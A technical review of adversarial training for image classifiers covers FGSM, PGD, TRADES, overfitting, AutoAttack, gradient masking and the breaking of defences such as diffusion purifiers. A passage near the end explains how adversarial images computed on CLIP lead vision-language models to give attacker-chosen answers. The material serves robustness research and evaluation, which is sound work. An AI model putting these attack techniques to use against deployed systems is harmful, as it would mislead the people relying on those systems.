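If a developer could solve the attacker's inner problem exactly, finding the worst allowed change to each training image, and bring the resulting loss close to zero, no allowed change could fool the network on those images. But finding the exact worst change is NP-hard for neural networks, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Each image also needs a separate search. The network's robustness therefore depends on how bad a change the training attack can find in a reasonable time.

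### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, tackles the inner problem in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y) )

1. Run the image x through the network and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. For each value, it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises.
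3. Keep only the sign of each number in the gradient.
4. Move every pixel value by the full budget ε in the direction of its sign.
5. Clip any value that has left the permitted range.

For a linear classifier, this step finds the exact worst case. The ship-or-truck classifier from the background section has y = +1 for a ship, y = −1 for a truck and a score s. A common loss for such a classifier is ln(1 + e^(−ys)), and its gradient with respect to the pixels is the list of weights multiplied by a single number. The size of that number varies between images, but its sign depends only on the class. The signs of the gradient therefore depend only on the weights and the class, and they stay the same everywhere within the budget. With a budget of 8/255, FGSM makes the same changes as the attacker in the background example and raises the ship's loss from 0.47 to 0.95, the highest loss any allowed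 change can produce.

Adversarial training of a linear classifier therefore needs no attack at all, because the worst case has a formula. The developer minimises the average of

ln( 1 + exp( ε‖w‖₁ − ys ) )

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this with L1 regularisation, a standard technique that adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. Here the penalty sits inside the loss instead, so it fades for images that the classifier gets right by a wide margin.

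In a deep network, the gradient can change direction within the budget, so a full step may overshoot the point of highest loss. Suppose an image consisted of a single number, and its loss after a change δ were 3 + δ − δ², with a budget of 1. At δ = 0 the loss is rising, so FGSM moves to δ = 1, where the loss is 3, the same as without an attack. The loss is highest at δ = 0.5, where it is 3.25.

### Many steps: PGD and the training loop

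Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write out the procedure as follows:

1. Start with a change δ that is zero or random within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Move every number in δ by a step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. If a number in δ is now above ε or below −ε, set it back to that limit. This is the projection.
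5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Suppose the budget is 8 and the step size is 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. The change to one pixel value starts at +5. If the gradient is positive for two steps, the change goes to +7 and then to +9, which the projection reduces to +8. If the gradient then turns negative, the next step brings the change to +6. In the one-number example above, two steps of 0.25 from zero reach the worst change. An attacker can also restart PGD from several random points and keep the worst result.

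Adversarial training runs this attack inside an ordinary training loop. For each batch, the developer runs PGD with the parameters fixed, computes the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the parameters, and updates them as in standard training. The developer discards the adversarial examples after the update, because the attack computed them against a network that has since changed. A ten-step attack needs ten gradient computations before each update, so adversarial training is slow.

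The update treats δ as fixed, although a real attacker would respond to the new parameters. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that a small step against the gradient at the exact worst δ also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold, since PGD finds only approximate maxima and the networks are not smooth functions, but in their experiments the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

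### The first results with PGD

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples, giving clean and attacked digits equal weight in the loss. This even reduced the network's error on clean digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Most later work builds on training against PGD, which Mądry and colleagues published in 2017.

Mądry and colleagues first checked whether PGD could reasonably approximate the true inner maximum. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test images. The runs ended at many points far apart from each other, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients. They acknowledged that there might still be isolated points with much higher loss that gradient methods do not reach.

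For CIFAR-10 they used a wide residual network, a common image classifier, and trained it against seven PGD steps of size 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. A network of this design reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training. The adversarially trained one gave these results:

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
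| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a network with standard training | 86.0% |

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 86% accurate on adversarial examples made for a standard network, almost twice its accuracy under 20-step PGD, so testing it only on those examples would have overstated its robustness. The MNIST results also depended on the strength of the attack. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, accuracy was 93.2% under 40 steps from one starting point and 89.3% under 100 steps from 20 starting points. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant "but still far from satisfactory".

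Network size also mattered. Small networks that could learn to classify clean digits gave every image the same class when trained against PGD. Mądry and colleagues explain that a boundary that stays some distance from every training image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the classes.

### The sudden failure of one-step training

Since most of the cost lies in the attack steps, training against FGSM would be far cheaper. Wong and colleagues tested whether it could work on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, and attacked the trained networks with 50-step PGD from ten starting points:

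| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

One-step training with a random start and a suitable step size came within five points of PGD training. With other settings it failed completely, and the failure did not show in the clean accuracy. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting.

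In an experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, an FGSM-trained network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0% around the 23rd pass through the training data, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. This jump did not reflect robustness. The network's loss had become so curved around each image that the gradient at the image no longer pointed towards a change that would cause an error, so FGSM produced harmless examples and the network trained on those.

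The cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget measures the curvature of the loss. It is 1 if the loss is linear around the image and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. When the network failed, the average cosine dropped sharply.

Researchers disagreed about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought it helped by exposing the network to changes of every size, whereas plain FGSM always moves each pixel by the full budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD training example to use the full budget at every pixel. Attacked accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety in size made no difference. They argued instead that a random start followed by clipping makes the change shorter, and that the gradient is a better guide over short distances. With the step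 of 10/255 from the table, the change is about as long as one that moves every pixel by 7/255. Training with plain FGSM at 7/255 gave an attacked accuracy of 45.4%, compared with 45.6% with the random start.

If they are right, a random start should only delay the failure, and experiments support this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a random start worked up to a budget of 9/255, but accuracy was 0% at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that in longer training runs, a random start delayed the failure from about the 20th pass to the 70th. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty that keeps the gradients within the budget aligned. Other methods choose better starting points, for example by reusing changes from earlier passes. According to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), work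 on these fixes still hasn't adequately explained why the failure occurs.

### What a developer may claim

The failed networks show how little a low training loss proves. Whatever change δ̂ an attack finds,

L(θ, x + δ̂, y) ≤ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The loss on the examples an attack finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss (see the background section). The developer can bring it close to zero either by making the network robust or by making the attack fail. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment, training switched from making the network robust to making the attack fail within a few passes. PGD is much harder to defeat in this way than FGSM, but it also gives only a lower bound.

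Adversarial training therefore supports only a narrow claim. For 45.8% of the test images, 20-step PGD, with the settings Mądry and colleagues describe, found no version within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 that their CIFAR-10 network misclassified. Such versions may still exist, and the result does not show that the network would do as well at 10/255, against ℓ2 changes or against rotated images. Stronger attacks have since broken many other defences that looked good in their developers' own tests.

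Some direct evidence suggests that PGD's estimates of robustness can be close to the true values. Wong and colleagues trained two small MNIST networks, one against PGD and one against FGSM with a random start, and then computed their exact robustness with an optimisation method that considers every allowed change. At a budget of 0.1, the PGD-trained network was robust on 96.7% of digits, compared with PGD's estimate of 97.7%. For the FGSM-trained network, the exact figure was 96.8% and the estimate was 97.5%. The exact method was too slow for a budget of 0.3 or for networks trained on larger pictures, so these results don't show how large the gap is in those cases.

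### TRADES: separate terms for accuracy and stability

Mądry and colleagues' objective uses only attacked images, so the developer has no direct control over how much clean accuracy the network gives up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

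Natural error is the share of clean images that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right although a wrong answer lies within the budget. Their training method, TRADES, has one loss term for each part:

L( f(x), y ) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L( f(x), f(x′) )

The first term compares the network's prediction on the clean image with the correct class. The second term, weighted by 1/λ, compares its predictions on the clean and attacked images.

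In practice the second term is usually the KL divergence between the two sets of class probabilities, as in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.8 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The first term is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. The divergence is about 0.10, and multiplying it by a weight of 6 gives 0.63, so the total loss is 0.85. Plain adversarial training would give a loss of −ln 0.6, or 0.51, regardless of the network's output on the clean image.

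TRADES uses PGD with a different objective, searching for the image on which the model's output differs most from its output on the clean image. That difference and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the attack has to start from a tiny random change. The second term of the TRADES loss does not involve the correct class, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled images.

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on a small residual network for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255:

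| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased attacked accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about four. Raising it further to 5 added only six points of attacked accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by more than five. A larger TRADES network with a weight of 6 had 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% attacked accuracy, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network under the same attack. Increasing the attack from 20 to 1,000 steps reduced the TRADES network's accuracy by only 0.2 points, which suggests that PGD had found most of the adversarial examples it could. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 entries, in which other teams attacked the defenses. However, other kinds of attack may do better. *AUTO-ART*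 (Talluri, 2026) cites a 2025 paper that found misleading gradients in TRADES networks trained with certain settings.

### Robust overfitting

Much of TRADES's apparent advantage came from when its developers stopped training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked the error under ten-step PGD. The error on attacked test images was 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the parameter updates. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

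In standard training, developers can usually train for as long as they like without harming accuracy on new images. Adversarial training behaved differently on every dataset that Rice and colleagues tried:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Best error under attack | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
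| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Robust overfitting is a different problem from catastrophic overfitting, the collapse of one-step training. A network with catastrophic overfitting withstands the attack it trained against but fails under a stronger one. With robust overfitting, the network withstands the training attack on training images but not on new ones.

The best remedy was early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that had the lowest error under attack during training. Plain PGD training with early stopping had an error of 43.2%, almost the same as the 43.4% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES, also using an early version of the network. When Rice and colleagues trained a TRADES network to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. They concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all the gains credited to new algorithms since 2017. Their own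 best error figures are slightly too low because they picked the best version by its error on the test set. Using a separate set of images to pick the version would avoid this bias.

Rice and colleagues also tried penalising large weights, covering parts of the training images, and blending pairs of images and their labels. None of these methods beat early stopping. Only adding unlabelled images did, at certain points in training.

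### Extra and generated images, larger networks and weight averaging

Later records came largely from more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers generated more with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. By 2023, adversarial training on tens of millions of these images had raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack to about 71%.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examines how the number and quality of generated images affect adversarial training. It measures quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, for which lower is better. One generator had an FID of 35.5 when it removed the noise in five steps and 1.8 when it took 20. Networks trained on better images had a lower loss under attack, and extra images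 stopped helping sooner if their quality was poor. One network trained without any real CIFAR-10 images reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.3% on clean images.

Their best network was a very large wide residual network trained on 500 million images, with seven generated images for every real one. They trained it with ten PGD steps of size 2/255 and the TRADES loss with a weight of 5. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack.

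It also used weight averaging. Alongside the parameters θ that training updates, the developer keeps a running average

θ_avg ← 0.995 · θ_avg + 0.005 · θ

and uses the averaged network in the end. With these numbers, half of the average comes from the latest 138 updates, so the quirks of any single update largely cancel out.

A smaller network can be more robust than a larger one trained with the same amount of computing. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters using as much computing as the earlier record holder, which had 267 million. The smaller network was trained on more images and reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the larger one.

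The next improvement, a 2024 method called MeanSparse, modifies an already robust network without further adversarial training. It replaces values inside the network that are close to their usual average with the average itself, which removes small deviations, including many caused by an attacker, before they reach the next layer. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a MeanSparse network of the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues' best one, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy under attack is about 1.6 points higher than that of their network, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Removing small deviations can also deprive an attack of useful gradients, so attacks tailored to the method test such a gain better than a standard set of attacks.

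### The leading results

These are the main steps on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255:

| Year | Method | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3% | 45.8% | PGD, 20 steps |
| 2019 | TRADES (Zhang and colleagues) | 84.9% | 56.6% | PGD, 20 steps |
| 2020 | PGD training with early stopping (Rice and colleagues) | – | 56.8% | PGD, 10 steps |
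| 2024 | Generated images, larger network (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.7% | 73.7% | AutoAttack |
| 2024 | MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% | AutoAttack |

The early and late rows are not strictly comparable because they use different attacks. AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD and usually gives a lower accuracy than PGD alone, so the real progress is probably somewhat greater than the table shows. Clean accuracy rose along with attacked accuracy, but it is still below the clean accuracy of the best standard models.

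RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. When Bunzel surveyed it in July 2026, MeanSparse networks led all four of its rankings for attacks of this kind:

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
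| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The newest of the 186 models in the survey dated from 2024, so no new leader had appeared in 2025 or the first half of 2026. Newer work may be missing from the leaderboard, which includes only models that researchers submit.

On ImageNet, the leading model is a Swin-L, a large vision transformer. In 2020, Wong and colleagues' FGSM-trained ResNet-50 scored 30.2% under PGD at the same budget. Generated images contributed less to this progress than on CIFAR-10. The leaderboard lists 29 of the 30 ImageNet models as using no extra training data. Results on CIFAR-100 show the risk of generalising from CIFAR-10. The image size and budget are the same, but with 100 classes instead of ten, the best model withstands AutoAttack on fewer than half of the images.

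Even on CIFAR-10, 100% accuracy under attack may be out of reach however a network is trained, because some attacked images no longer clearly show their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network and showed the attacked versions to three members of their team and to GPT-4. They judged 727 of them invalid for this reason, including some that had become convincing pictures of something else. Excluding the invalid images would raise the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

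If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be about 90%. The study was small, and the participants were not independent of the research. The images were also not designed to fool people, so the figure does not measure how well people would withstand an attack aimed at them. The result still suggests that a budget of 8/255 is large enough to change what some of these tiny pictures show.

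### Image encoders in vision-language models

Large pretrained models often use an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers (an embedding) instead of a class. CLIP's encoder, for instance, gives a picture an embedding close to those of captions that describe it. The vision-language model LLaVA passes the output of such an encoder to a language model, which answers questions about the picture (Gupta and Passerone, *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, 2025). An attack on the encoder can therefore affect everything built on it. Gupta and Passerone describe experiments in which researchers computed adversarial images on CLIP and then used them on other large vision-language models, which often gave the answers the attackers wanted.

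Adversarial training carries over to encoders with a change of loss. An encoder has no fixed list of classes, so the developer can use the distance between embeddings:

min over φ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ]

Here φ₀ is the original, fixed encoder, and φ is the copy being trained. PGD searches for the change to the picture that moves φ's embedding furthest from the original one, and the developer trains φ to keep the two close. This training requires no labels. Because the embeddings of clean pictures also stay close to their old values, the language model can often use the new encoder without being retrained.

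An attacker wants to change the model's final answer. A small shift in the image embedding may change an important word in that answer, while a large shift may change nothing. Evaluators therefore have to run PGD on the complete system, from pixels to generated text, rather than rely on distances between embeddings. Even then, a good result demonstrates robustness only to changes in the image, not to changes in the text of the question.

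## What a good score against attacks leaves unproven

A network's accuracy under attack can overstate its robustness for two reasons. The attack in the test may be too weak to find adversarial examples that exist within the perturbation budget. A real attacker may also ignore the budget and change the input in a way that nobody trained or tested for. Testing with stronger attacks helps with only the first problem.

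### Gradient masking

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss. Gradient masking occurs when a defence leaves attackers without useful gradients but does not remove the adversarial examples. The networks that scored well against FGSM but 0% against PGD were an example of this.

Multiplying a network's scores by a constant can be enough to mask its gradients. Suppose a network with three classes gives the right class a score of 5 and the others 3 and 1, so the right class has a probability of 0.87. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the network's decisions, but it brings the probability so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the loss and its gradient are both zero, and PGD doesn't move from its starting point. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*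 (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports almost exactly this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made PGD far more effective.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) is the best-known study of the problem. It examined nine defences with claimed but unproven robustness to white-box attackers, all from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

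One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row changes in jumps, which makes the gradient useless. Athalye and colleagues ran the network with the real encoding but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient, a technique called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). With the encoding and adversarial training combined, the developers had reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. The new attack reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The developers had trained the network against a weak attack, which did not teach it to withstand stronger ones.

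Another defence randomly resized and padded each ImageNet picture before classifying it. The gradient for one random resizing is a poor guide to the next, so Athalye and colleagues averaged over many:

∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ f(tᵢ(x))

where each tᵢ is one random transformation. This method, expectation over transformation (EOT), lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. The defence's developers had dismissed such an attack as computationally impossible.

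Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- a one-step attack works better than a many-step one
- a black-box attack works better than a white-box one
- an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images
- random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed
- a larger budget does not make the attack more successful

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign, because adversarial examples computed on a different network cut its accuracy to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack left it at 80%. Other researchers then began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), because some defences mask gradients without showing the signs.

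### Thirteen defences and their own adaptive tests

An adaptive attack is one that someone designs for a particular defence, knowing how it works. By 2020 nearly all developers of new defences tested them this way. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether the tests were good enough. They picked 13 defences from leading conferences, 12 for images and one for speech recognition, and defeated all of them. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10:

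| Defence | ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy in earlier tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the largest values in each layer, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Several networks combined by an error-correcting code | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Several networks trained to differ from each other | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Blending the input with other images | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
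| Deleting and reconstructing pixels, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| One adversarially trained detector per class | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

Some of these networks kept a fair amount of their accuracy, but not necessarily because of the defence. The network that blends images was 42.5% accurate under attack without any blending.

Ordinary improvements to the attack defeated the ensemble of differing networks. The ensemble's developers had run PGD for only ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps brought it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. Three attempts per image lowered it to 7%, and a few repetitions of a different kind of attack made the ensemble misclassify the remaining images. An evaluator who stopped at any earlier point would have overestimated the ensemble's robustness.

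Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break any of the 13 defences. They conclude that the developers had tested their defences inadequately, and that nobody can fully automate such testing because no single attack would have worked on all of them.

### AutoAttack as a minimum test

Croce and Hein automated as much of this testing as they could in AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as a failure if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps, halve the step size when progress stalls, and go back to the best point found so far. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients, so it can succeed where the gradient is masked.

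One version of PGD uses the standard loss. The other uses a loss that rescaling cannot affect:

DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the score of the right class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example with scores of 5, 3 and 1, this loss is −2/4 = −0.5. With scores of 500, 300 and 100, it is −200/400, which is also −0.5.

Croce and Hein tested 49 published models that involve no randomness. Accuracy was lower than the developers had reported for all but one of them, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for eight. Four of the CIFAR-10 models show why they combined several attacks:

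| Model | PGD, standard loss | PGD, DLR loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Developers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Network with very large scores | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Network with a new training loss | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Keeping only the largest values in each layer | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

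PGD with the standard loss would have made the third network look like the most robust of the four.

AutoAttack became the standard because it needs no tuning, takes about as much computation as the evaluations developers were already running, and tests every model the same way. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, adopted it for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. The leaderboard's maintainers run the test themselves and promise to switch if someone finds a consistently stronger standard attack that needs a similar amount of computation.

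Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test, and the last row of the table shows why. AutoAttack left that defence with 18.5% accuracy, while Tramèr and colleagues reduced a similar network to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step. Square Attack had done 12 points better than any gradient attack, which is a sign of gradient masking. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. In less extreme cases, an attack cited by Talluri did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences by correcting for gradients in which one part of the loss outweighs another.

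Researchers have also begun to test the attacks themselves. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which gives each attack the same number of passes through a network and measures how close it comes to the smallest successful change that any of them found. The true smallest change may be smaller still, so AttackBench ranks attacks without showing how far they all are from it.

Some critics think AutoAttack is too strong. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detectors catch almost all of its images at 8/255, so the images would rarely succeed in practice. This is a fair point about attackers who use AutoAttack unchanged, but attacks can also be adapted to a detector. Tramèr and colleagues defeated one with a reported detection rate of 71.4% by making adversarial images whose scores resembled those of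 ordinary images. Their final attack fooled the classifier every time and was never detected.

Tests are also often weak when the attacker cannot see the network and has to compute adversarial examples on a substitute. Evaluators usually choose substitutes with standard training. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) ran nine attacks across 181 models and found that defended substitutes work better against defended targets. Leaving out defended substitutes understated the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73.

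### Cleaning images with diffusion models

Some developers clean the classifier's input rather than change the classifier. In diffusion purification, they add random noise to the image to mask the attacker's changes. A diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier classifies the result. This defense is hard to evaluate because the computation is long and its outcome is random.

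Athalye and colleagues tested PixelDefend, an earlier defence of this type. They computed the gradient as if the cleaning step left the image unchanged, and lowered accuracy from 46% to 9%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why the same shortcut fails on diffusion models. The approximation is good for simple filters and JPEG compression, which barely alter a clean image, but diffusion purifiers alter even clean images considerably, so the attacker gets a wrong gradient. Surviving such an attack is therefore weak evidence that a diffusion purifier is robust.

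The best-known diffusion purifier, DiffPure, originally scored about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned how its developers had tested it. PGD with full gradients, averaged over random runs, lowered the estimate to 46.84%, as *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) recounts. *ADBM* (2024) used many more runs and steps and measured 45.83%, with 90.49% clean accuracy. These figures put DiffPure close to Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network from 2017, although it had originally seemed far ahead of adversarial training.

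Such tests take a lot of computing power. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a first attack on a diffusion purifier did no better than random noise because its gradients carried no usable signal. A second attack lowered accuracy to 14.1%, but only against a weakened version of the purifier with nine diffusion steps, and it took two days on two A100 processors. A team with less computing power might have stopped after the first attack and called the defence robust.

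When a defence is random, its measured robustness also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Suppose an adversarial image fools the purifier in 30% of random runs. A test that submits it once will usually count the image as safe, but an attacker who submits it ten times succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) both criticise single-run tests for this reason. *DiffBreak* argues that the apparent robustness of diffusion purification collapses once evaluators allow for repeated tries.

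It is also doubtful whether purifiers remove the attacker's changes at all. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested them against an attacker who knows the random numbers in advance. The purifiers depended on randomness to avoid effective attacks and had little ability to clean the image.

### How well plain adversarial training has held up

Despite so many failures elsewhere, the accuracies reported under attack for plain adversarial training deserve some trust. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masking in the network of Mądry and colleagues and could not disprove the claims made for it. Croce and Hein lowered its accuracy only from 47.0% to 44.0%, and that of the TRADES network from 56.4% to 53.1%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attack that uses a different objective and no restarts but gives the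 same estimates as AutoAttack. Agreement between attacks that work differently makes it less likely that they all miss the same large set of adversarial examples.

The drop can be large. One adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network fell from 28.1% to 19.0% under AutoAttack, losing a third of its reported accuracy. The good record is also for adversarial training alone, and a developer who adds a new component can't assume it still applies. Thermometer encoding and the reconstruction of deleted pixels both made adversarially trained networks less robust than adversarial training alone did.

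For a network with plain adversarial training and no signs of masking, we can reasonably treat an AutoAttack score as a good estimate of its robustness, though probably a few points too high. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) accepts that adversarial training remains robust in experiments, but points out that this robustness does not carry over to other threat models.

### Changes outside the budget

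Diffusion purifiers' scores depend heavily on the threat model. *TARO* (2026) reports a test of two purifiers against an attack from DiffBreak that makes smooth, broad changes to an image. The attack has no ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget and instead limits how different the image looks, as measured by a model of human perception. Both purifiers scored 0.0%. This does not contradict DiffPure's 45.83%, which holds for a different set of allowed changes.

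Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that resisting one kind of change can conflict with resisting another, so a developer can't always train against every kind. In their artificial task, each example belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the class, and each of many weak, noisy features has an average of +η in class +1 and −η in class −1.

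An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 (ℓ1 adds up the sizes of all the changes) can flip the strong feature. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η can shift all the weak features to look like those of the other class. A +1 example with shifted weak features then has exactly the same distribution as a −1 example with a flipped strong feature. In both, the strong feature usually points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. A classifier that labels more of one group correctly therefore labels more of the other incorrectly, so its accuracy averaged over the two attacks cannot exceed 50%.

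Real images need not behave like this, but Tramèr and Boneh found conflicts there too. No network they trained against several attacks was as robust as networks trained against each attack alone. On MNIST, training against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes together gave only about 50% accuracy under attack, partly because of gradient masking during training.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, improved on earlier methods by computing a step for each norm at every stage of PGD and keeping the one that raised the loss most. Their CIFAR-10 network withstood all three kinds of change on 47.0% of images, compared with 40.6% for the earlier methods. The conflict is therefore less severe in practice than in the artificial task, at least for these three norms and the budgets they chose.

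A developer can train only against attacks that somebody has thought of. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, first released in 2019, introduced ImageNet-UA to test how well models withstand attacks they were not trained against. It includes 18 new attacks that do not use a norm budget, such as elastic warping and snow. The attacker adjusts the snow to cause an error, whereas the snow in ImageNet-C is random. The study found that existing measures of robustness did not capture how well models coped with these attacks, and that other training strategies could beat standard adversarial training. Like LAION-C, the test loses its value once developers train on it.

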